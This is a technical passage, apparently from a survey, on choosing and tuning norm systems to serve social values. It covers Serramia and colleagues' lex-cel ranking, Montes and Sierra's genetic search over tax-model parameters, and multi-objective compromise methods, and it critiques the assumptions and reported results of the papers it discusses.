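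The last step ranks whole norm systems. Serramia and colleagues call it anti-lex-cel because it runs in the other direction, from single norms to sets. It counts how many of a system's norms come from the top rank, how many from the second, and so on, and again compares the counts in dictionary order. A system with only free crossing has the counts (1, 0), so it ranks above a system with a passport check, a security check and a form for everyone, which has (0, 3).

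The best system is the highest-ranked one that is sound. Seven norms already give 128 subsets to rank, so Serramia and colleagues turn the ranking into an optimisation problem. Let $m_j$ be the number of norms in rank $j$, counting from the top. Each norm in rank $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = 1 + \sum_{j>i} m_j\, w_j ,$$

which is one more than the weights of all lower-ranked norms put together. The program maximises the total weight of the adopted norms under the usual constraints. At the airport, the six safety norms weigh 1 each and free crossing weighs 7.

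Serramia and colleagues prove that one system ranks above another exactly when its total weight is larger. In the highest rank where the two systems have different numbers of norms, the better system has at least one more norm, and that norm outweighs everything the other system could gain in lower ranks. They call the resulting optimisation problem a linear program, though it is an integer program like the earlier ones.

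The calculation therefore uses numbers again, but they only encode the order, and the decision-maker doesn't supply them. These weights can also grow very large. If every norm has its own rank, the weights double from each norm to the next, and with sixty norms the largest is about $6 \times 10^{17}$, which has more digits than solvers normally keep. One way to avoid this is to maximise the number of top-ranked norms first, then hold that number fixed and do the same for the next rank.

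### Where the ranking and the weighted sum disagree

A weighted sum that gives free movement 2 and safety 1 makes a different choice at the same border.

| Norm system | Weighted sum of values | Total weight under the ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| Free crossing | 2 | **7** |
| Passport, security check, form for all | **3** | 3 |

Serramia and colleagues attribute this to the bias towards quantity described earlier, and conclude that the weighted sum goes against the stated preference for free movement. Their conclusion assumes that preferring free movement to safety means preferring one norm that promotes free movement to any number of norms that promote safety. The ranking doesn't imply this, because it doesn't specify how much more free movement matters than safety. Each method adds its own assumption about that. A weighted sum would also choose free crossing if free movement had a weight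 above 3.

The ranking method also keeps the bias towards quantity. If the authority ranks the two values equally, all seven norms tie, and the method adopts as many as it can. It therefore chooses three safety norms over the single norm of free crossing. Serramia and colleagues report two winning systems, which differ in whether travellers show an identity card or a passport. Their own definitions give six, because a form for locals only, or for foreigners only, counts as much as a form for everyone.

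### The dominant set selection problem

A school admitting students or a coach picking a team faces the same task of choosing a set of things based on preferences over their features. *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) defines the general problem. Its inputs are a set of elements, a ranking of features, a list of which element has which features, and a test of which sets are feasible. To compare two sets, the method orders the members of each from best to worst and finds the first position where they differ. The set with the better member at that position dominates. If one set runs out before any difference appears, the longer one dominates. A solution is a feasible set that no other feasible set dominates.

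In norm selection, the elements are norms, the features are the values they promote, and the feasible sets are the sound norm systems. The 2021 version fixes a fault in the 2020 method by applying lex-cel directly to the values each norm promotes. Suppose one norm promotes the first and third values in a ranking and another promotes only the second. Under the 2020 definitions, the first norm's set must rank both above and below the second norm's set, so the two norms tie. The 2021 version correctly ranks the first norm higher because it promotes the top value.

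The method needs both lex-cel and anti-lex-cel because an ordered list of norms doesn't determine which ones to adopt together. Suppose three norms tie for first place and one of them conflicts with the other two. Someone working down the list might pick that one, which would rule out the other two. Anti-lex-cel compares sets of norms and chooses the pair. The 2021 paper uses the weights given above to solve the whole problem as a binary integer program, provided that linear or quadratic constraints can express which sets are feasible.

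Serramia and colleagues also give an argument for anti-lex-cel. They list four conditions and prove that no other way of turning a ranking of elements into a ranking of sets meets them all:

- If one element ranks above another, the set containing only the first ranks above the set containing only the second.
- The names of the elements make no difference.
- If a set ranks at least as high as another, adding elements to it makes it rank strictly higher.
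- If a set ranks strictly above another, it stays above when the other set gains elements that are all worse than every element of the first.

The third condition makes sense only if every candidate norm is beneficial, which the method assumes. The fourth condition rules out trade-offs.

### Norms that harm values

The 2021 method uses only yes-or-no answers, so it cannot record that a norm harms a value or promotes one only slightly. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, replace these answers with graded labels, such as very harmful, harmful, neutral, good and very good. Their ranking method, multi-criteria lex-cel, compares norms on the most preferred values first. Within each group of equally ranked values, it first compares each norm's number of "very good" labels minus its number of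 "very harmful" ones, and then does the same for the milder labels.

The order is strict. In one of their examples, an option that is very harmful for the top criterion and very good for another comes last, below an option that is neutral for the top criterion, harms two others and benefits none. By the same rule, a norm that slightly harms the top value ranks below one that has no effect on any value, however much the first norm promotes the other values.

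The thesis combines this graded ranking of norms with anti-lex-cel to choose norm systems. Since anti-lex-cel treats every added norm as an improvement, the authority has to remove the harmful candidates before applying it.

### What strict priority gives up

If free movement has strict priority over safety, a norm that shortens queues by a few seconds can displace any number of conflicting norms that prevent serious accidents. Yes-or-no answers make this worse, because the slightest promotion counts as much as the strongest. Graded labels distinguish slight from strong promotion, but only when comparing norms on values of the same rank, so a large gain in safety still can't make up for a small loss of free movement.

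The ranking method also gives priority to norms rather than to values, which can lead to a choice that you wouldn't expect from its stated aim of serving the preferred values. Suppose free movement ranks above privacy. One norm promotes both values, and it is incompatible with three other norms that promote only free movement. Lex-cel ranks the norm with two values first, so it weighs 4 and the others weigh 1 each, and the method picks it alone. A weighted sum with 2 for free movement and 1 for privacy gives that norm 3 and the other three a total of 6, so it picks the other three. The ranking method therefore ends up with two fewer norms that serve the top value, in exchange for one benefit to a lower value.

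Serramia and colleagues say that their notion of dominance rewards excellence, and that the context determines whether this is appropriate. They mention prizes and scholarships as suitable uses, and leave for future work methods that let one feature compensate for another. A border authority, however, can often say roughly how much delay it would accept for a given gain in safety, and a ranking gives it no way to use that knowledge.

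## How does simulation find the best settings for a norm?

A simulation can take account of what happens once a norm is in force, which promotion scores and rankings do not, but only if somebody can model the society. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) set out a four-step method, which they develop in their 2022 paper. The designer lists the variables that describe the state of the system, writes norms with adjustable parameters, defines a value function for each value, and then searches for the parameters that give the highest alignment.

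Only the last step is automatic. The parameters don't have to be continuous numbers. For example, a norm about access to television programmes could have a yes-or-no parameter for whether the viewer is under age. But each parameter needs a permitted range. If a constraint involves several parameters, Montes and Sierra advise putting them all in the same norm, which lets the designer change or remove one norm without breaking another.

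### The tax model

Each of the 200 agents in the tax model starts with a random amount of wealth, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. The program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, a number Montes and Sierra chose arbitrarily. Evaders don't start paying when the fine is raised, because the agents never change their behaviour.

| Norm | Parameters | Permitted range |
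|---|---|---|
| Collection | Tax rate on wealth, one for each group | 0 to 1 |
| Repayment | Share of the common fund, one for each group | 0 to 1, adding up to 1 |
| Detection | Chance of catching an evader in a round | 0 to 0.5 |
| Fine | Surcharge, as a fraction of the tax due | 0 to 1 |

The 0.5 limit on detection represents the difficulty of enforcing tax law. A caught evader owes the tax plus the fine, but never pays more than it owns. After the fund grows by 5%, each group divides its share equally among its members, including evaders.

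The equality score, $1 - 2G$, depends on the Gini index, which for $n$ agents with wealth $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average wealth $\bar{x}$ is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}},$$

or half the average difference between two agents, relative to average wealth.

Montes and Sierra take fairness to mean that evaders should end up poor. The value function is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the proportion of evaders in the poorest group. It reaches +1 when all ten evaders are in that group, which is possible because the group has 40 places. Without any norms, about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest group by chance, and fairness scores -0.59.

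### Estimating alignment

The program estimates the alignment of a norm system by averaging the final grades of 500 simulated paths, each ten rounds long. Estimating an average from random trials is called Monte Carlo sampling.

The accuracy of the average grade depends on how much the grades vary between paths. Grades between -1 and +1 cannot have a standard deviation above 1, so with 500 paths the standard error of the average is at most about 0.045. It is much smaller when most paths end in similar states. Halving the standard error takes four times as many paths.

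Grading only the last state means a society that becomes equal in the first round scores no better than one that does so in the tenth. Montes and Sierra mention that one could instead grade every state along the path and take the average or the minimum. The number of rounds also matters, because the settings that are best after ten rounds may not be best after fifty.

### The genetic algorithm

Montes and Sierra search for the parameters with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the better candidates. Hjelmblom had also used one in *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* to design norm systems before deployment, but sought efficient norms. In the tax model, each candidate is a list of twelve numbers that specifies a complete norm system. The search begins with 100 random candidates, and the program estimates the alignment of each by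 simulation.

The algorithm picks each of the two parents in a separate tournament, drawing two candidates at random and taking the one with the higher alignment. A mediocre candidate can still become a parent if it is drawn against a worse one, which keeps some variety in the population.

The two parents produce children by intermediate recombination, which blends their parameters one at a time. If the parents have the values $a$ and $b$ for some parameter, a child gets

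$$a + \alpha(b - a), \qquad \alpha \text{ random between } -p \text{ and } 1 + p.$$

Montes and Sierra set $p$, a parameter of the algorithm, to 0.25. Parents with tax rates of 20% and 40% can then have a child with any rate from 15% to 45%. Because children can fall outside their parents' range, the 2021 version omits the random mutations that most genetic algorithms use to explore. The program also adjusts the repayment shares so that they still add up to 1.

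Once there are enough children, they replace the old population, except that the five best old candidates replace the five worst children. This rule, called elitism, ensures that the best estimated alignment never falls from one generation to the next. It can also preserve a candidate that scored well in its simulations only by luck, a problem covered in a later section.

The search stops when a candidate's alignment exceeds 0.9, when 50 generations pass without a new best candidate, or after 500 generations. Each generation requires 100 × 500 = 50,000 simulated paths, so a search that runs to the limit requires 25 million. With ten rounds per path and 200 agents, that is 50 billion updates of an agent's wealth, which is feasible only because each update takes a few arithmetic operations. The designer has to run a separate search for each value.

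Testing every combination of settings would take far more computation than using the genetic algorithm. The model has eleven free parameters, because the fifth repayment share follows from the other four. A coarse grid with ten levels for each parameter would contain 100 billion norm systems, two million times the maximum number that the algorithm tests.

### The settings it found

The table puts the equality schedule next to the settings that the search found for fairness, with groups listed from poorest to richest.

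| | Best for equality | Best for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Repayment shares | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Alignment without norms | 0.34 | -0.59 |

The next table shows how these rules work in the first round for a law-abiding agent with the average wealth of its group. It leaves out the effect of the ten evaders on the fund.

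| Group | Wealth before | Equality: pays | Equality: gets back | Equality: wealth after | Fairness: pays | Fairness: gets back | Fairness: wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 12.8 |
| Second | 30 | 8.7 | 16.7 | 38.0 | 9.0 | 33.2 | 54.2 |
| Middle | 50 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 51.5 | 18.5 | 60.6 | 92.1 |
| Fourth | 70 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 65.3 | 50.4 | 34.6 | 54.2 |
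| Richest | 90 | 24.3 | 9.9 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 13.0 | 43.6 |

Under the equality settings, the richest group pays a lower rate than the group below it, but it also gets back less, 13% of the fund against 26%. Overall, the groups' gains and losses follow a regular pattern, from a gain of about 13 for the poorest to a loss of about 14 for the richest. The groups stay in the same order of wealth, but the gaps between them narrow.

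Repeating this for ten rounds brings the agents close together. If everybody paid 27% and received an equal share, the gap between any two law-abiding agents would shrink by 27% each round, leaving about 4% after ten rounds. Montes and Sierra explain the moderate rates as a compromise, since moving too much money from rich to poor would make the two groups swap places.

The fairness settings are harsher. An alignment of 0.93 means that, on average, 96.5% of the evaders finish in the poorest group. An evader who escapes detection quickly joins the richest group, because the law-abiding agents there pay around two thirds of their wealth in every round. But the chance of escaping ten rounds in a row is only about 1 in 400. An evader in the poorest group is unlikely to leave it, because the whole group shares 2% of the fund.

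Montes and Sierra note that detection and fines are no tougher here than under the equality settings, and conclude that the norm works mainly by taking money from the groups where undetected evaders gather and giving it to the middle. This understates the role of fines. With a fine of 56% of the tax owed, an evader taxed at 66% must pay 103% of their wealth, and one taxed at 72% must pay 112%. Evaders in the two richest groups therefore lose everything the first time the authorities catch them.

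These rules also hurt agents who obey them. The wealth of an average member of the richest group falls from 90 to 44 in one round, even if that member has not cheated. Since the poorest group always has 40 members, it includes at least 30 law-abiding agents as well as the evaders. The value function counts only evaders, so the search did not penalise this harm.

### Good enough rather than optimal

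Montes and Sierra call these norm systems optimal, but their search stops once alignment passes 0.9, so better ones may exist. If the program ran as they describe, the best candidate for equality had an alignment of 0.9 or lower in one generation, and the search ended in the next when a candidate reached 0.95. A higher threshold might improve the result, though a genetic algorithm doesn't guarantee finding the maximum.

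Different rules can do about as well. By a rough calculation, a flat tax of 30% with equal repayments, a 50% chance of detection and a fine as large as the tax would also score about 0.95 for equality. Even confiscating all wealth in every round and sharing it out equally would score about 0.91 with the same detection rate, which would have been enough for the search to accept this norm system and stop. All law-abiding agents would then own the same amount, and only evaders who had recently escaped detection would own a different amount.

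The exact figures in the published schedule therefore mean little, including the difference between one group paying 29% and the next 26%. A designer can run the search several times from different random starts to see which features recur. The equality score is nearly the same for a 30% tax and a 100% tax, so if the difference matters to people, the designer has to build it into the value function or the permitted ranges.

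### Why not follow the gradient?

Many optimisation methods use a gradient, the rate at which the result changes with each parameter, to adjust all the parameters in the direction that improves the result fastest. Montes and Sierra rule out these methods for their problem because they have no formula for alignment in terms of the tax rates, only estimates from simulations, and they regard the estimated quantity as not differentiable.

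Averaging the derivatives of individual runs can fail to show how a setting affects the average result, as the detection rate illustrates. For each evader, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and count the evader as caught if the number is below the detection rate. If the program raises the rate from 44% to 44.1% and reruns the simulations with the same random numbers, almost all of them end exactly as before, while in a few the authorities catch one more evader. The result of a single run therefore changes only in jumps, and its derivative is zero everywhere else. Averaging these derivatives also gives zero, even though the average result changes. *Automatic Gradient Estimation for Calibrating Crowd Models with Discrete Decision Making* (2024) describes the same problem in models of evacuating crowds, where simple averaging gives biased estimates.

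One can still estimate a gradient by moving each parameter slightly up and down and simulating both versions. With twelve parameters, this takes 24 estimates of alignment, or 12,000 paths. A full genetic search uses 25 million paths, enough for about 2,000 such gradients. But each gradient relies on small differences between noisy averages, and every added parameter requires two more estimates.

Newer techniques avoid most of this computation. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, compute derivatives through the simulation program, as software for training neural networks does. Where the program makes an abrupt choice, they leave the simulation unchanged but replace the jump with a smooth curve when calculating the derivative. The resulting gradient is slightly biased, but one run can show how sensitive the result is to each parameter.

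Quera-Bofarull and colleagues tested this on models of workers forming companies, agents foraging for sugar, and an epidemic. The epidemic model includes rules much like parametric norms, such as a quarantine with a start date, an end date and a probability that infected people comply. They used the gradients mainly to fit the models to data, which took less computing than comparable methods without gradients, and to measure how sensitive the models were to their parameters.

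The same approach could help choose norms. In the tax model, one would have to smooth the detection of evaders, the sorting of agents into groups, and the count of evaders in the poorest group. The results could be unreliable. *Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models* (2023) warns that a common way of differentiating through random draws guarantees neither unbiased nor low-variance gradients. Following a gradient may also lead to a local peak, where every small change makes things worse although better settings exist elsewhere. With twelve parameters and a fast simulation, a genetic algorithm is a reasonable choice. Gradients are more attractive with hundreds of parameters.

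### Other ways to search

For larger models, Montes and Sierra also recommend simulated annealing as an alternative to genetic algorithms. This method keeps a single candidate and changes it at random. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. Like a genetic algorithm, it needs no gradient, and it is simpler to program. A genetic algorithm has the advantage when many processors are available, because they can simulate the whole population at the same time.

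Bayesian optimisation is better suited to slow simulations with few parameters. It fits a statistical model to the alignments measured so far, then tries settings where the predicted alignment is high or the prediction is still very uncertain. Choosing each trial carefully is worthwhile when a single simulation takes minutes or hours. The tax model has few enough parameters, but its simulations run so quickly that there is less to gain from this care.

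Exact methods work when there are few candidates and someone can write down every possible course of events. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) compares three sets of rules for two fishers who compete for fishing spots. For each set, a program builds a game tree of all the moves and their consequences, works out what self-interested fishers would do, and calculates the probability of every outcome. From one fisher's point of view, alignment with equality is 0.50 if the two may fight over a spot, 0.76 if the first to arrive has the right to it, and 0.84 if the first to announce a spot has the right to it.

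The program calculates these averages without random sampling, and by comparing all three sets it is guaranteed to find the best one if the model is right. Montes developed this approach because the earlier method has to restart the whole search whenever a user wants to add a norm, which the thesis calls a major limitation. In the newer system, a user can add a higher-priority rule that overrides existing rules where they conflict, and the program rebuilds the game. But someone still has to propose each rule, and testing every combination becomes impractical as the list of rules grows.

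A heuristic search can also calculate the quality of each candidate exactly. *Evolutionary-Guided Synthesis of Verified Pareto Optimal Policies* combines a genetic algorithm with Markov chains, models that give the probability of moving from each state to every other. Its examples come from software services and robot control. Exact calculation requires a model small enough to analyse completely, so it cannot be used on the tax model as it stands, because wealth can take any value.

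Stronger guarantees can require a very large amount of computation. Perelli's *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* studies how to constrain a system so that it has an equilibrium, and how to do so within limits on cost. The procedures take between doubly and triply exponential time. Doubly exponential means that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Larger problems

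Montes and Sierra warned in 2021 that even a fairly small number of norms could make the search require too much computation, and in 2022 they left the question of how the computation grows to future work. The computation is roughly proportional to the number of candidates tested, multiplied by the number of paths, rounds and agents. Doubling the number of agents therefore roughly doubles it, or may quadruple it if agents influence each other in pairs. It is harder to predict how many more candidates a search needs when the designer adds parameters, because that depends on how the parameters interact.

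The most direct follow-up increased the number of values but kept the same twelve parameters. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) used the tax model to compare four evolutionary algorithms that each look for a range of compromises between values. They ran each algorithm 30 times for 500 generations, with populations of up to 100 for two values and 210 for five.

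The best algorithm depended on the number of values. With two values, NSGA-II did best, averaging 0.90 on a measure of how good and how varied the compromises were, while MOMBI2 scored 0.03. With five values, MOEA/DD did best with 0.39, while MOMBI2 scored 0.38 and NSGA-II scored 0.32. An algorithm that works well on a small version of a problem may therefore be a poor choice for a larger one.

Riad and colleagues also report better results than Montes and Sierra, but the comparison is unfair. Their paper limits the detection rate to 50%, yet the published solutions have rates between 92% and almost 100%. The repayment shares should add up to 100% of the fund, but they total between 269% and 372%. The number of evaders also varied at random instead of staying at ten. Catching nearly every evader, and perhaps paying out more money than the fund contains, makes the task easier.

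The method does not seem to have moved far beyond this example. *Machines that now what matters* (Sierra, 2025), the slides of a conference talk, still illustrates it with the same taxes and the same two values. The talk adds analysis of the results as a fifth step, after which the designer goes back to revise the norms and values. This makes sense given how the fairness settings affect law-abiding agents, but each revision requires another search.

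More realistic agents would require much more computation. Some researchers now simulate people with language models, and a full search of the tax model would take 50 billion calls to a language model if every update required one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests using simple mathematical models to find out which design choices matter and where the risks are concentrated, then running the more demanding simulations only for those cases. In norm synthesis, a genetic algorithm could search a simple model, and a few dozen of the best norm systems it finds could then be tested with more lifelike agents. The shortlist would still depend on the simple model, so it might leave out a norm that works only because of how real people respond to it.

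## What if several values pull in different directions?

Each search in the tax model optimised for a single value, often to the detriment of the other. The schedule tuned for equality lets most evaders become rich, so it scores -0.28 on fairness. The schedule tuned for fairness still scores 0.60 on equality, because it happens to narrow the spread of wealth.

Montes and Sierra describe such conflicts in terms of compatibility. The values in a set $V$ are compatible to degree $d$ under a norm system $N$ if

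$$\text{Algn}(N, v) \ge d \quad \text{for every } v \in V.$$

The highest possible $d$ is the lowest alignment with any of the values. Equality and fairness are therefore compatible to degree -0.28 under the first schedule and 0.60 under the second.

Whether values are compatible depends on the norms as well as the values themselves. A society in which everyone owns almost the same amount, with the evaders slightly poorer than the rest, would score close to +1 on both values. The searches found no tax rules that produce such a society, and one obstacle is that the authorities can catch an evader at most half the time.

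If one value has strict priority, the designer can use the schedule tuned for it. Otherwise, the designer can combine the values in one score, maximise the worst-served value, or produce a range of compromises for people to choose from. Montes and Sierra tried both a combined score, which was a product, and maximising the worst-served value.

| Norms tuned for | Equality | Fairness | Product score |
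|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Worst-served value | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| No norms | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 |

### Combining the values in one score

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, which can hide the sacrifice of one value. Here are two invented norm systems, with equal weights:

| | Equality | Fairness | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
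|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | -0.10 | **0.40** | -0.09 | -0.10 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.12** | **0.35** |

The weighted sum favours A, although A harms fairness. Anyone who sees only the total of 0.40 cannot distinguish A from a norm system that scores 0.40 on both values.

The choice can also be very sensitive to the weights. Among the four tuned schedules in the tax model, the one with the highest weighted sum is the schedule tuned for fairness if equality has a weight below about 0.31, the schedule tuned for the product if the weight is between 0.31 and 0.82, and the schedule tuned for equality at 0.83. Raising the weight from 0.82 to 0.83 lowers fairness from 0.88 to -0.28. A search over all possible settings might find schedules in between that make this drop less abrupt.

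Choosing norms by a weighted sum of values can miss a good compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose three norm systems score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two values. If the weights sum to 1, one of the two extremes always gets at least 0.5, while the balanced system gets 0.45. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives conditions that rule this out, namely concave objectives and convex constraints, but a simulated society may not meet them.

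Montes and Sierra multiply the two grades instead, so a high score requires good grades on both values. Since two negative grades would give a positive product, they reverse the sign in that case. Like the fairness schedule, the resulting norms give the poorest group only 2% of the fund. The tax rate is 2% for that group and between 56% and 79% for the others. The fine is 77%, higher than in either single-value schedule. Montes and Sierra suggest that the search relied more on fines because fines hurt only evaders.

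In the published figures, this product ranks the schedule tuned for equality below no norms, at -0.26 against -0.22, even though the schedule is better on both values. This happens because, when fairness is negative and equality positive, any gain in equality lowers the product. Rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying would fix this. With the average grades in the table, the schedule tuned for equality would then score about 0.35 and no norms about 0.14, while the schedule tuned for the product would still come first with 0.80.

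A more recent tax model, in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), avoids the problem because it multiplies total production by one minus the Gini index, and neither factor is normally negative.

Some evidence suggests that people like the compromises that come from maximising a product rather than a sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to choose between health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum and the second the larger product. When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses favoured the proposal with the larger product and 37 the one with the larger sum. With charts, between 145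 and 165 of 216 favoured the larger product.

These participants were dividing benefits between groups of people, which is not quite the same as balancing values. A group that gets almost nothing has grounds to complain, whereas a loss of fairness may not harm any particular group. Moore and colleagues note that the mathematics also applies to conflicts within one person, but that the assumptions may not hold there.

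### Maximising the worst-served value

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family of rules, which Moore and colleagues order by how strongly they penalise inequality. The minimum is at the far end, since it ignores everything except the worst result. Montes and Sierra apply it to values and look for the compatibility-maximising norm system:

$$N^\ddagger = \arg\max_{N \in \mathcal{N}} \; \min_{v \in V} \; \text{Algn}(N, v)$$

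Their search found norms that score 0.74 on both values. Compared with the schedule tuned for the product, these norms gain 0.03 on equality and lose 0.14 on fairness, and Montes and Sierra concede that this is arguably not much of an improvement. The new schedule does less for fairness even though it has the heaviest fine of all the schedules (85%) and a higher chance of detection than the product schedule (45% against 31%). In the sample run they plot, the agents end up in two clusters, one with less than 50 units of wealth and one with more, and all the evaders are in the poorer cluster. Many people would hesitate to call that a good balance between equality and fairness, but the Gini index does not penalise a split into two classes as such.

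The formula averages each value over the simulated runs and then takes the lowest average. Taking the lowest value in each run first, and then averaging, can change which norms win. Suppose that under norm system A, half the runs end with equality at 1 and fairness at 0, and the other half end with equality at 0 and fairness at 1. Under B, every run ends with both at 0.4. The formula gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.4, so A wins. With the order reversed, A scores 0 and B still scores 0.4, so B wins.

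| | Average equality | Average fairness | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

The average of the minimums is never higher than the minimum of the averages, because in each run the minimum is no higher than either grade. The two are equal when the same value comes out worst in every run. Montes and Sierra's formula would select A, under which one of the two values, determined at random, fails completely in every run. People live through only one course of events, so a designer who wants both values served in the same society should take the minimum within each run and then average. This method is an ordinary alignment search with the minimum as its value function.

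In either order, the result depends on how the designer grades the values. An equality score of 0.74 means a Gini index of 0.13, while a fairness score of 0.74 means that 87% of evaders are in the poorest group. These outcomes have no obvious claim to be equally good. If the designer graded equality as $1 - G$ instead of $1 - 2G$, the "balanced" schedule would score 0.87 on equality and 0.74 on fairness. The schedule tuned for the product would score about 0.86 and 0.88, so it would have the higher minimum score.

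The minimum also stays the same when a value that already scores above the worst one improves. It ranks scores of (0.74, 0.74) and (0.74, 0.90) equally, although the second is clearly better.

### Finding a range of compromises

One norm system dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A norm system is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such systems. Comparing norm systems this way requires no weights or judgement about how much equality is worth a given amount of fairness.

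Evolutionary algorithms can search for the whole front at once. One of the best known, NSGA-II, works like the genetic algorithm described earlier but ranks candidates by non-dominated sorting. The table shows this sorting for the schedules above and two invented ones, X and Y.

| Norm system | Equality | Fairness | Which systems dominate it? | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | None | 1 |
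| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | None | 1 |
| Tuned for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | None | 1 |
| Tuned for the worst-served value | 0.74 | 0.74 | None | 1 |
| X | 0.65 | 0.80 | Tuned for the product | 2 |
| Y | 0.90 | -0.40 | Tuned for equality | 2 |
| No norms | 0.34 | -0.59 | All the others | 3 |

The algorithm first finds the candidates that no other candidate dominates and puts them in front 1. It sets these aside, puts the candidates that are now undominated in front 2, and repeats this until every candidate is ranked. It then fills the next generation one front at a time, starting with front 1. If only part of a front fits, it picks candidates with few close neighbours, which keeps the compromises varied.

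When Riad and colleagues compared NSGA-II with three other algorithms on the tax model, they gave different agents different values. The government wants equality, and the middle wealth group wants fairness. The other three "values" are really financial interests. The richest group wants the largest possible share of total wealth, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible relative to the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. They gave the second-poorest group no value of its own so they could see how the others' values affect it.

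The scores quoted earlier for these algorithms are hypervolumes, which measure the size of the region between the compromises found and a very bad reference point. Riad and colleagues also used IGD+, which measures how far an algorithm's compromises fall short of the best pooled across all the algorithms. A lower IGD+ is better. The table gives the averages on both measures.

| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
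|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | **0.904** | **0.056** | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | **0.386** | **0.039** |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

When only equality and fairness were optimised, NSGA-II's lead in hypervolume over SPEA2 and MOEA/DD was not statistically significant. When all five values were optimised, MOEA/DD was clearly best on IGD+ and statistically tied with MOMBI2 on hypervolume.

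NSGA-II probably declines because dominance becomes rarer as values are added. If two candidates have independent random scores, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 for two values but only 1 in 16 for five. Most candidates then land in the first front, so sorting gives the search little guidance. MOEA/DD relies less on dominance because it also divides the problem into many smaller ones, each with a different balance of values.

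A norm system can be Pareto-optimal and still be terrible for most people. In the first version of their study, Riad and colleagues listed the solution that best served each value. The one that most favoured the richest group gave it 99.9% of all wealth, taxed the poorest group at 98% and scored -0.60 on equality. If no other norms give the richest group as much, no other solution dominates this one, so it is Pareto-optimal.

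Later studies address related problems. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) reports the effects of a trade tax, a consumption tax and a cap separately for welfare, survival and inequality in a simulated economy. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues design an environment in which an agent learns to respect several moral values while pursuing its own objective.

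### Who picks the compromise?

With a weighted sum, whoever sets the weights largely decides the outcome. With a product or a minimum, the outcome depends partly on the scales used to grade each value, which is easier to overlook. A Pareto front leaves the decision open, so somebody still has to choose among the norms on it.

In their later version, Riad and colleagues let the simulated citizens vote. Each citizen picks a norm parameter at random, such as the tax rate or the repayment share for their own wealth group, and votes for the solution in which that parameter is highest. The solution with the most votes wins. As written, the rule makes a citizen who picks taxes vote for the highest tax on their own group. The votes also have no connection to the groups' values. The poorest group's only stated value was a low tax rate, but the winning solution taxes it at 71%, a higher rate than for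 any other group.

Software can also make the choice without anyone noticing. Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, examined EpidemiOptim, a published toolbox for designing epidemic policies. It uses NSGA-II to find a set of compromises, then picks one by adding up the rescaled costs with equal weights, a rule that plays no part in the search. They rebuilt this procedure around a small epidemic model, and in 64% of 500 runs the final choice differed from the policy that came first at the search stage. The equal weights may not be the only cause, because the two stages also treated randomness differently. The practical difference was modest. Both policies imposed nearly the strongest possible restrictions, but the infection levels that triggered them differed by 0.44 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues recommend using one shared definition of the outcome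 at every stage, which makes the stages consistent but leaves open which definition is right.

Another approach is to ask people for their own weights and combine them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that produces a single set of weights for a whole society, with a parameter that ranges from utilitarian to egalitarian. Someone has to choose that parameter, and the result may represent nobody well. In the paper's own method, people state their priorities, how they interpret each value, and how far they are willing to concede. The algorithm then forms groups of like-minded people, each with its own agreement.

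These agreements suited individuals considerably better than the results of existing methods did, on data from a public consultation and a European values survey. This is unsurprising, since each person only has to agree with people who already think like them. The method could work well where groups can live under different rules, such as in separate online communities, but a country with one tax schedule would still have to choose between the groups' agreements.

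## How much does each norm contribute to the result?

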